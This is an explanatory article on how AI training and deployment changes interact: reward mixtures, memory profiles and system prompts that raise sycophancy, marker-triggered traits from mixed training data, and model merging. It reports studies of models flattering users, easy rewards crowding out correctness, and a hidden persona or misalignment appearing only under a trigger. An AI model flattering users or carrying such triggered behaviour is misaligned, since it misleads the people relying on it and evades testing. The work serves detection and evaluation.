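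Normalisation is another reason not to take the percentages in the constructed example too literally. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), GRPO does not converge to the exponential formula. With large groups, its objective divides the reward by the reward's standard deviation, so the final balance depends on how much rewards vary across the model's own responses. The formula therefore shows the direction of a change's effect, but measuring its size requires a training run.

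### When an easy reward dominates

The weights and the normalisation determine how strongly a signal favours one existing response over another, but not how easily the model can learn to satisfy it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained two code-writing models on several rewards, including a format reward that checked only that the output contained extractable code and a test reward that ran the code against tests. The format reward rose almost to its maximum early in training, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. When they added more easy rewards, those rewards accounted for most of the rise in the total, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only the total.

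The effect differed between the finished models. The table gives the share of problems on LiveCodeBench, a hard programming benchmark, for which all three attempts passed every test.

| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Format only | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| Both | 8.9 | 8.7 |

DiffuCoder did worse with both rewards than with either alone. Ouyang and colleagues do not list either model's score before this training, which the interaction formula needs, so the interaction can only be expressed in terms of that starting score. For DiffuCoder, it equals the starting score minus 20.0, so the two rewards undermined each other unless the model had solved at least 20% of the problems before training, which is more than it solved after any of these runs. For Dream-Coder, it equals the starting score minus 3.0, so any starting score above 3% would make it positive.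 The same pair of rewards could therefore weaken each other in one model and strengthen each other in another. Each score comes from a single training run, so an unlucky run could account for part of the difference.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for correctness with one for keeping answers under 4,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, even though correctness was one of the two rewards. The share of its answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

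Lowering the weight of the easy reward did not work well as a remedy. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. With GDPO, accuracy then rose to 57.7%, above the starting model's, and 12.3% of answers were too long. Developers could similarly count a user's thumbs-up only if the reply passes a check for flattery, but they would first need a reliable check.

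*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) also found that giving a reward more weight does not always raise its score. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in 48 configurations to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The rewards measured whether a diagram followed the rules of the notation, whether people could easily understand it, and whether it matched the description. With equal weights, Llama scored 0.926 on following the rules. When the researchers gave this reward 60% of the weight, the score fell to 0.662. For Qwen, more weight on understandability raised that score from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered rule-following from 0.888 to 0.812, while more weight on matching the description slightly reduced the match.

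Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weighting should be the default, but their controls make the Llama result less certain. They ran two implementations of the same equal-weight reward, which should have given the same result. Llama scored 0.869 with one and 0.926 with the other. When they repeated the comparison without first fine-tuning the model on examples, the scores were 0.839 and 0.664. The 0.664 is almost identical to the score they attributed to the 60% weighting, so this low-quality pattern can also occur with equal weights. With only one run per setting, the effect of the weights cannot be separated from chance differences between runs.

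Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the influence of easy rewards automatically. Their method starts from GDPO and replaces each weight with

effective weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly the correction applies. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, a format reward at 95% of its range has an effective weight of 0.05, while a correctness reward at 40% has 0.60. In mathematics, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons.

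This correction could be dangerous for a signal that limits a harm, because such a signal scores close to its maximum when it is working. If the primary signal in the constructed example gave full marks to every candid reply and none to flattery, then at 1.8% flattery s would be 0.982, and with γ = 1 the correction would remove about 98% of the signal's weight. Wang and colleagues point out that their method does not require the model to preserve objectives it has already achieved. Anyone using it alongside a signal against sycophancy would have to exempt that signal or give it a fixed minimum weight.

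### Adding a reward to a working mixture

The experiments closest to a developer's decision add one signal to an existing mixture. Liu and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for staying within the length limit, and then trained another version with a third reward for code that runs without errors. With the third reward, errors were rarer on all four test sets under both GRPO and GDPO. On one test set, the error rate fell from about 14% to 4% or less.

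The new reward's side effects depended on the algorithm. Under GRPO, overlong answers became more common on three of the four sets, rising from 5.2% to 11.2% on one, while pass rates changed by at most 2.4 points. Under GDPO, the pass rate fell on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and overlong answers became more common on two. The smaller differences may be noise. In every case, the new reward would have passed a release check based only on the error rate.

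Liang and colleagues call this kind of loss the *multi-reward alignment tax*. They argue that combining several preferences into one training signal makes them compete within each update, so the model does worse on each of them than it could have. To test this, they trained models on tool calling with a correctness reward alone, then with a format reward added, then with a length reward as well. Each run lasted 6,000 steps. They compared three existing methods, which were GRPO with a weighted sum of the rewards, GRPO with the rewards multiplied together, and GDPO.

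Correctness clearly fell as rewards were added under GDPO and under the multiplied version of GRPO. With the weighted sum, correctness stayed fairly stable, but the model learned format and length much less well. So adding rewards did not weaken every objective, and the choice of method affected which ones weakened. If a developer switches methods while adding a signal, an established signal may weaken because of the switch rather than the new signal.

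Liang and colleagues propose an alternative, *PRISM*, that keeps the rewards apart during training. One model learns a separate mode of responding for each reward and another for failures of any kind, and the system combines their predictions to choose each token. Correctness hardly changed as the number of rewards grew. In the main tool-calling comparison, PRISM's correctness was about the same as GDPO's (36.2% against 36.4%), and its formatting was slightly better (95.2% against 93.8%). PRISM needs more computation for every response, but the developer can change the balance between rewards without retraining. Measuring how the model behaves at many different weights would therefore take much less computation.

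### Rewards from users' reactions

None of these experiments used feedback from real users, the signal that OpenAI's staff blamed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such feedback at Meta, using the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, raising the share of loved replies in the examples to 10%. They chose the heart partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, a link that was weaker for thumbs-up ratings.

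They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. The Love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which was added without rescaling the other two weights. Each reward had its own set of prompts. In an A/B test, each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Love weight | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
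|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in Love reactions but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. Replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the model sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had not finished. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the reward model learned to associate farewells with approval. Han and colleagues say that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

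The Love reward also depended on another signal to keep it in check. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the researchers decided to rely on the safety reward to counteract the bias. OpenAI described the same arrangement for its primary reward signal. It works only while the restraining signal is strong enough, so every later change to the mixture has to preserve that strength.

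Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a fixed "optimization budget", part of which was used up by the Love reward. This would be dilution, even though they did not change the other weights. For safety, opposition is at least as likely, since they found that safety and Love were negatively correlated. Helpfulness and Love were positively correlated, so dilution better explains the fall in helpfulness, although needless farewells probably contributed. Training a fourth version with a neutral signal at a weight of 0.3 would have helped to separate dilution from opposition. If helpfulness had also fallen in that version, the cause could not have been anything that users liked.

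The Love reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts also predicted the rate of Love reactions in A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier models. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to stop releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those other checks are essential because a model that flattered users more might well pass this one with a higher score. The researchers reported no measure of sycophancy, so their results do not show how much of the extra approval came from flattery.

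### Checks before a new signal joins the mixture

Developers can make the first two of these checks with responses they have already saved. The last requires training.

1. **Log each reward separately.** Record the average of every signal throughout training, and how much it varies within groups of responses to the same prompt. Verma recommends looking at the reward components first when the total reward rises but test results fall. Include signals whose weights have not changed, since those are the ones a new signal can dilute. A restraint that slips from 98% to 95% of its maximum may look stable on a graph, but the behaviour it restrains may have more than doubled.

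2. **Compare effective weights before and after.** Under GRPO, a signal's effective weight is its nominal weight times its standard deviation within the group, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For the primary signal in the example of the four replies, it falls from 1 to 0.71. It is also worth scoring matched pairs of flattering and candid replies with the old mixture and the new one, using the same normalisation as in training. If the gap in advantage between them shrinks, the new mixture discourages flattery less, whatever the nominal weights. Where signals have separate prompts, count how many prompts each one loses.

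3. **Sweep the new weight inside the full mixture.** Train with the new signal at zero and at several other weights, keeping every other signal that will be in the release. Han and colleagues found such sweeps effective at limiting over-optimisation. Repeat at least the zero setting and the intended one, because identical set-ups can give very different results. Add one run with a neutral signal that has the same weight and varies as much as the new one. If the old restraint weakens there too, the cause is dilution, and the developer can raise the restraint's weight or lower β. If it weakens only with the real signal, the signal itself rewards the harmful behaviour and needs a condition, a lower weight or better data. Judge every run on a test of the harm that is not one of the rewards.

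## Checking memory, system prompts and training data against each other

Reward signals interact during training, where the logs can show one of them declining. Memory and the system prompt act later, when the model reads them along with a user's question, so the same stored note or instruction can affect two models differently. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse only in some cases. Experiments since then have also had mixed results and suggest some reasons why.

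### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a research chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, each in one continuous conversation. The conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as *agreement sycophancy* if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample. Each model answered under three conditions: without context, after a student's conversations, and with a *memory profile*, a summary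 of the student that a model had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with own conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
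| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A profile raised Gemini's rate from 30% to roughly 75%, an increase of 45 percentage points that the study reports as 45%. Llama's rate changed with the conversations but not with the profile. However, Llama answered with gibberish after 38% of the conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile.

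Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Putting unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length before the question raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

If memory affects two models differently, switching models and turning on memory interact. Memory profiles raise the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. If change A replaces GPT 4.1 Mini with Gemini and change B turns on memory profiles, the interaction I is therefore 45 − 16 = 29 points. Switching to Gemini lowers the rate from 73% to 30% without memory, but only from about 89% to 75% with it, so two-thirds of the improvement is lost. The interaction remains in log-odds, where a profile adds about 1.9 for Gemini and 1.1 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A profile adds 1.4 for Claude, so much of Claude's apparent difference from GPT 4.1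 Mini arises because GPT 4.1 Mini started at 73% and had less room to rise.

Jain and colleagues also measured *perspective sycophancy*, in which a model's answer mirrors the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained political topics with and without a student's conversations, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But with each step up a five-step scale of how accurately the model could describe the student's politics, the ratings rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A developer who tested only with histories about coursework and recipes would probably not detect this behaviour.

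The study has an important confound because whenever the model received a memory profile, it also received an instruction to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They also had to build the profiles themselves, because companies do not offer their chatbots' memory features to outside developers.

### Profiles of invented users

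Larger studies with invented users agree that the effect of memory varies, but they don't always agree on its direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. It counted agreement as a failure only when the person's claim called for correction or challenge. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the failure rate in every model, by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

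This study also has all four results needed to measure the interaction between a profile and a long conversation. The conversation consisted of 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and code. Alone, it lowered the failure rate by 1.45 points, while the profile alone raised it by 6.97. Together they raised it by 2.42, so

I = 2.42 − 6.97 + 1.45 = −3.10 points

The profile had less than 60% of its usual effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the question. A developer who tests profiles only in new chats will overestimate their effect in conversations like these, but testing only in long chats will miss the worst case.

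*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that a profile can also make a model less willing to go along with the user. The study gave nine models randomly generated personas, and a judge model compared each personalised answer with a generic one. If personas made no difference, the personalised answer would show more of a given trait in half the comparisons. On requests for advice, it showed more emotional validation in 66% of comparisons and more hedging in 70%, but it more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models became both warmer and more critical. In debates, though, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

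Kelley and Riedl used questions of blame from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, and found that personas had no effect on whether the models held the user responsible. This is hard to reconcile with increases of up to 45 points. One possible explanation is that Kelley and Riedl assigned personas at random and did not tell the models how to use them, whereas Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and told the models to personalise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a mismatched profile has little effect is consistent with this explanation. Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position over ten rounds of argument, and their result fits too. The model did not give in more often when it knew the opponent's persona, but it did when the rebuttals were based on the persona's experiences.

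### Stored notes and the prompt around them

Commercial memory systems extract short notes from past conversations and insert them into later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five models. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They mainly measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

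On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation and 40.2% when it received Mem0's notes instead. The other four models switched between 41.0% and 69.8% of the time with Mem0. The effects on science and medicine questions were much smaller. GPT-5.2's switch rate rose from 4.9% to 7.8% with Mem0, and MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS than with the full conversation.

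Bensal and colleagues blame note extraction, which can preserve the user's belief but lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. When the user had been right, Mem0 corrected about 87% of the moral answers that the model had first got wrong, so turning memory off would remove that benefit along with the harm.

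The researchers also separated the notes from the wording that introduces them. They gave a model either the full conversation or the extracted notes, with either a minimal prompt or the prompt that normally presents stored memories. These are the rates at which it switched to the user's answer on moral questions:

| Context | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
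| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Using notes instead of the full conversation adds 15.1 points under the minimal prompt, and using the memory prompt adds 8.8 points with the full conversation. If these effects were additive, combining the notes with the memory prompt would give a rate of 36.5%. The actual rate is 31.2%, so the interaction I is −5.3 points, or about −0.5 in log-odds. The two changes seem to cause some of the same harm. However, repeated runs elsewhere in the study often varied by a point or two, and I combines the noise from four rates.

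This overlap also affects repairs. A team that restored the minimal prompt but kept the notes would gain only 3.5 points, rather than the 8.8 it might expect from testing the prompt on full conversations. Replacing the notes would help more. When Bensal and colleagues stored a prose summary of both sides of the conversation instead, the rate with GPT-5.2 fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of factual recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. Adding a warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5%, and recall accuracy fell to 72.6%. Developers who tested that warning with memory switched off would miss both the lower rate and the loss of recall.

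Prompt edits can also interact with one another, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short may have done.

### Training data that looks harmless alone

One way to check a new dataset is to fine-tune a model on it and look for unwanted behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can fail badly. On their own, some datasets taught a model almost nothing of a particular trait, but they taught it clearly when combined with clean data that did not contain the trait either.

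In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to name birds. Every request came from a user called Michael, and every answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. When the researchers then asked unrelated questions that mentioned Michael, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies. The figure rose to 71.9% when the training data also included requests from other users, answered with modern bird names. The persona remained rare when the question mentioned somebody else. In related runs, training on only old names or only modern ones produced the persona in at most 4.9% of replies, so nearly all the effect came from the interaction between the two kinds of data.

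A small network that recognises handwritten digits behaved similarly. Some of its training images of the digits 0 to 4 had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labelled 7. The network then misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the increase.

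Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating under a prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping that the model will not cheat without that request. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under the cheating prompt after training on such examples alone, compared with 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples under an ordinary prompt raised the rate to 15.7%. The model trained on this mix had a rate of only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a test that used just that prompt would have missed the change.

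Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model to explain these results. It has two inputs, one for the task (naming birds) and one for the marker (the name Michael). In the marked data these always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the trait. The method they use, *ridge regression*, penalises large coefficients. Because the task is the stronger input, it needs only a small coefficient to account for the trait, and the regression gives it nearly all the credit. An ordinary question to the finished model does not involve naming birds, so the trait does not appear. Clean data shows the same task without the trait, which leaves the marker as the only explanation. In symbols,

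L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the marker. The numbers of marked and clean examples are nₚ and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the marked one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty limits the credit assigned to the task and the marker, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Without clean data, or with unrelated clean data, the last term is c/a, which is large, so L stays near zero. As the amount of related clean data grows, that term shrinks towards zero and L rises, from about 0.03 to a limit of 0.77 with the researchers' illustrative constants.

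The formula fits the overall pattern of the results, including the finding that general instruction data did not produce the bird persona. It does not explain why enough marked examples can sometimes teach the trait without clean data.

The evidence is also limited because, apart from the digit network, it comes from two small language models and data that the researchers constructed to have this structure. Nearly all the language experiments trained small add-on components rather than the full set of weights. In the earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, adding clean data weakened the effect of a harmful dataset, made no difference, or confined the behaviour to prompts with the marker.

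Ordinary development could still create the same structure by accident, for example when a company trains a final model on the outputs of several specialist models. If one specialist has an unwanted trait, its subject could act as the marker, while the other specialists' outputs provide clean examples for contrast. The final model might then show the trait only in that subject. Clarke and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

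### How much data mixtures usually depart from a sum

Other experiments with mixed data have found smaller interactions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test with a mixture of four harmful datasets. The researchers also trained on each dataset separately, using the same amount of it as in the mixture, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the mixture's effect. The interaction was about a tenth of the total shift in the model, below the threshold they had set in advance. A harmless mixture of the same size moved the model nearly as far, and the remaining difference was also about a tenth of the total shift. But the harmful mixture produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the harmless one 1.0%, so a small share of the total shift could still matter a lot.

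In pretraining, interactions between sources of text may be mostly helpful. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from small language models trained on different blends of text. It found 51 interactions that improved the models' predictions and 12 that made them worse. Scientific papers looked like a weak source when the analysis included only separate effects, but they were more useful when combined with web text. A team that dropped every source that did poorly alone could lose some of its best material.

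Knowing about such interactions does not always lead to a better choice of data. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports that including interactions between pairs of instruction datasets improved predictions of accuracy on neuroscience questions. Using those predictions to choose a mixture raised one model's gain from 5.03 to 5.37 points but lowered another's from 5.82 to 4.93.

Removing a small part of a fine-tuning mixture can also shift the best point to stop training on the remaining tasks, according to *mSFT* (2026). If a developer trains with and without a dataset for the same number of steps, some of the difference in results may therefore come from stopping one run at the wrong time.

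### Changes inside the weights

Changes that training makes within a model can also depend on one another. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the changes that training makes to the late layers still work when the early layers come from the base model. He ran all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and trained models, and calculated the interaction using the formula for I.

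The score for each combination was the difference in *logits* between the instruction-tuned model's preferred next token and the base model's, which is the log-odds of the first token against the second. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added 0.759 to this score on top of the base model's early layers and 2.439 on top of their own. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 1.68. The tuned late layers multiplied the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's by about 2 in the first case and 11 in the second.

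The exception was OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned for mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers worked about equally well with either model's early layers, adding 3.430 with the base model's and 3.275 with their own. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on other changes.

A controlled experiment by Zhou showed that the interaction also depends on how a model learns to respond. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair learned to choose the format from ordinary instructions, and the other from made-up code words. Learning the code words increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in another. Both versions followed the instructions almost perfectly, so their outputs did not reveal the difference. These measurements concern single tokens in artificially combined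 models, and Zhou does not claim that they predict the quality of complete answers.

Developers who merge models combine changes in a similar way. A specialist model's *task vector* is its weights minus the base model's weights. A simple merge averages the task vectors of several specialists and adds the result, usually scaled down, to the base model. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) points out that a task vector can change predictions outside the task that produced it, which is one reason merged models can lose skills their specialists had.

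*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges. Fifteen performed about as well as the base model or better, and the other seven fell far below it. In one of the failures, a mathematics specialist and a code specialist scored 84.4% and 81.8% on school mathematics problems, but the model merged from them scored 22.0%.

Improving specialist models can make their merger worse. Lee and colleagues trained one specialist on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and merging the two did no harm at first. Further training at a higher learning rate made each specialist better at predicting text in its own field, but the new merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model on six general benchmarks. Testing each specialist only in its own field would not have shown this drop.

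Researchers disagree about the cause. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes sign conflicts, where two task vectors move the same weight in opposite directions, as perhaps the most harmful kind of interference. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments, measures of sign conflict tended to predict the wrong outcome. A score based on how much the task vectors varied between specialists did better, correctly predicting the outcomes of 12 of 14 merges in advance. The overall size of the task vectors separated failures from harmless merges about as well, so large changes may be risky to merge whether or not they conflict.

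One of the seven failed merges supports this suspicion. It combined a code specialist with an instruction-tuned version of the same specialist, and their changes rarely opposed each other. The damage may have come from adding only part of a large change to the base model, rather than from an interaction between the two specialists. To test this, researchers would need to add each task vector alone, at the reduced strength used in the merge.

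### What to include in the tests

A developer can run the same sycophancy test on an old and a new model, with memory on and off, and calculate the interaction from the four results. If most people use the product with memory on, the release decision should depend mainly on the sycophancy rate in that setting. The rates with memory off help explain a problem but can make a new model look safer than it is, as in the comparison between GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini.

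The test conversations should resemble those of real users and pass through the actual memory system, since a profile written by hand cannot show that the system discards corrections. They should include cases where the assistant corrected the user and cases where the user was right. *PersistBench* (2026) suggests three kinds of memory that tend to produce sycophancy: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. Using unrelated text of the same length as a control separates the effect of personal information from that of a long context. Jain told MIT News, for *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that evaluations involving people take a lot of time and investment, so a developer might use synthetic histories for most tests and check them with a smaller set of real ones from consenting users.

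Every test should use the complete production prompt, including the text that introduces memories. When the prompt changes, the developer should test both the old and new wording with memory on. Any special prompt that appeared only with certain training examples needs its own test, because Clarke and colleagues found misalignment that appeared mainly under such a prompt.

For training data, the developer should compare the final mixture with and without the new dataset, training each version for the length of time that works best for it. Testing the dataset alone can catch an obvious problem, but a dataset that passes may still cause problems in the mixture. The developer should report results separately by subject, source and prompt format, because an average can hide a trait that appears in only one of them. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates or tags that identify the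 source of examples before mixing them, although they have not tested whether this helps. If the update merges weights, the merged model needs the same sycophancy and safety tests as any other candidate. Lee and colleagues' score predicts a collapse in general ability, but they did not measure safety.

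## How often concurrent product experiments interact

The experiments described so far mostly looked for interactions where researchers had a reason to expect them, so they are a poor guide to how often two ordinary changes interact. Companies that run large websites have far more data on this because they test many changes at the same time on the same users. A few have counted, from past results, how many pairs of tests interfered with each other. A low count would be encouraging for anyone who ships model changes together, if it carries over to models.

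### Why one user takes part in many experiments

Websites overlap their experiments because they don't have enough users to give each experiment its own. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues reported in *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (2013) that Microsoft's search engine Bing was running more than 200 experiments on any given day. If each had separate users, it would get at most half a percent of them, and its margin of error would be about 14 times as large as if every user took part. Many of Bing's ideas changed a key metric by only about 1%, but a 1% gain in revenue was worth $10 million a year in the United States. Tests that imprecise would have missed most of the effects the company wanted to detect.

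Testing software therefore puts each user in many experiments at once. For each test, it converts the user's identifier into an effectively random number, which decides whether that user gets the old or the new version. It does this afresh for every test, so a user's group in one has no bearing on their group in another. Two tests with even splits then divide the users into four groups of about equal size:

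| | Test 2: old version | Test 2: new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Test 1: old version** | Y00 (25% of users) | Y01 (25%) |
| **Test 1: new version** | Y10 (25%) | Y11 (25%) |

The team behind test 1 compares everyone in the bottom row with everyone in the top row. Half the users in each row also have change 2, so the comparison measures the main effect of change 1, which equals its effect alone plus half the interaction. Because all four groups exist, an analyst can calculate the interaction from data the company already has.

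Overlapping experiments cause trouble when their changes clash. *A/B Interactions* (2023), a post by Microsoft's experimentation team, gives the example of one test that changes an advertisement's text from black to red while another changes its background from grey to red. Red text might do well on a grey background, but a quarter of users would see red text on a red background and be unable to read the advertisement.

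The usual remedy is to sort experiments into *layers*. Each user takes part in at most one experiment from each layer, and the assignments in different layers are independent. The tests of text colour and background colour go into the same layer, so nobody gets both changes. A test of the ranking algorithm goes into another layer and can overlap with either. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) described this approach at Google, which was testing almost every change that might affect its users, including new machine-learning algorithms for ranking results.

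Layers have two drawbacks. They prevent a clash only if somebody foresees it, which is one reason Bing's software also alerted experimenters to interactions it detected in the results. They also leave the bottom-right cell of the table empty. If both colour tests succeed and the company launches both changes, it ships a combination that no user has seen. The same happens when a developer tests model changes only one at a time and then ships them together.

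### Two very different counts

The two most informative studies disagree by a factor of thousands.

| | Microsoft | Abbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | Every pair of tests running in four products | 27 important tests, each paired with the 50 treatments that overlapped with it most |
| Period | One day per product | Four months |
| Outcome | Every metric the product tracked | Whether a session ended in a purchase |
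| Threshold | Corrected for hundreds of thousands of comparisons | 5% for each comparison |
| Share that interacted | None in three products, 0.002% in the fourth | 21.4% |

Microsoft chose four products that each run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users, without isolating the tests from one another. For every pair of tests and every metric, the analysts calculated one test's effect separately for users on the old and new versions of the other, then checked whether the two effects differed by more than chance would explain. Each check produced a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two tests do not interact. If no tests interact, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% fall below 0.05. The spread was very close to even in all four products.

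In the product with detectable interactions, 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed one. The analysts inspected these by hand and found no case where a test had a significant benefit in one group and a significant harm in the other. This finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, because they would not have counted a clear gain in one group and a small, uncertain loss in the other.

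Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2025), in *The Critical Challenge of Using Large-Scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, studied a large online shop that used state-of-the-art methods for running overlapping tests. Their data covered 1.8 billion sessions by more than 50 million users. A typical session lasted a few minutes, yet 27% of sessions included at least six new treatments besides the one under study.

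The researchers estimated interactions with a method called *double machine learning*. One model predicted whether a session would end in a purchase, and another predicted whether it received the treatment under study, both using the user's characteristics and the other treatments in the session. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual values, then measured how strongly the remaining differences in treatment were associated with the remaining differences in purchases, and whether that relationship changed when each of the other 50 treatments was present. About a third of the 27 tests had five or fewer interactions, and nearly a quarter had more than 15.

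### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. Microsoft included every pair, and many of those changes would have affected unrelated parts of a product. It also counted each metric separately, so a pair that interacted on one metric out of 200 would add one interaction and 199 non-interactions to the total. Abbasi and colleagues selected tests that mattered to the shop's managers and paired them with the treatments that users most often encountered in the same session. They measured a single outcome, purchase, which changes to search, layout, advertising and checkout can all affect.

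They also used a much looser threshold. Pairing 27 tests with 50 treatments gives 1,350 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would flag about 68 of them even if nothing interacted. They mention no correction for this, but the 21.4% they found to interact is about 289 comparisons, so these false alarms could account for only about a quarter of their interactions.

Microsoft used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. With 200,000 comparisons and a 5% limit, a lone interaction would need a p-value below 0.00000025, which means an estimate more than five standard errors from zero. Abbasi and colleagues required about two standard errors.

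Testing for interactions at this scale requires some correction for multiple comparisons. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) points out that 100 concurrent tests form 4,950 pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce about 250 false alarms per metric. It recommends a stricter correction when false alarms do much more harm than missed interactions. For an AI developer, missed interactions may do more harm, since they can reach every user, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary retest.

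The corrections do not explain the whole difference. Microsoft's uncorrected p-values were spread almost evenly, so a 5% threshold would have flagged about 5% of its combinations, still far fewer than 21.4%.

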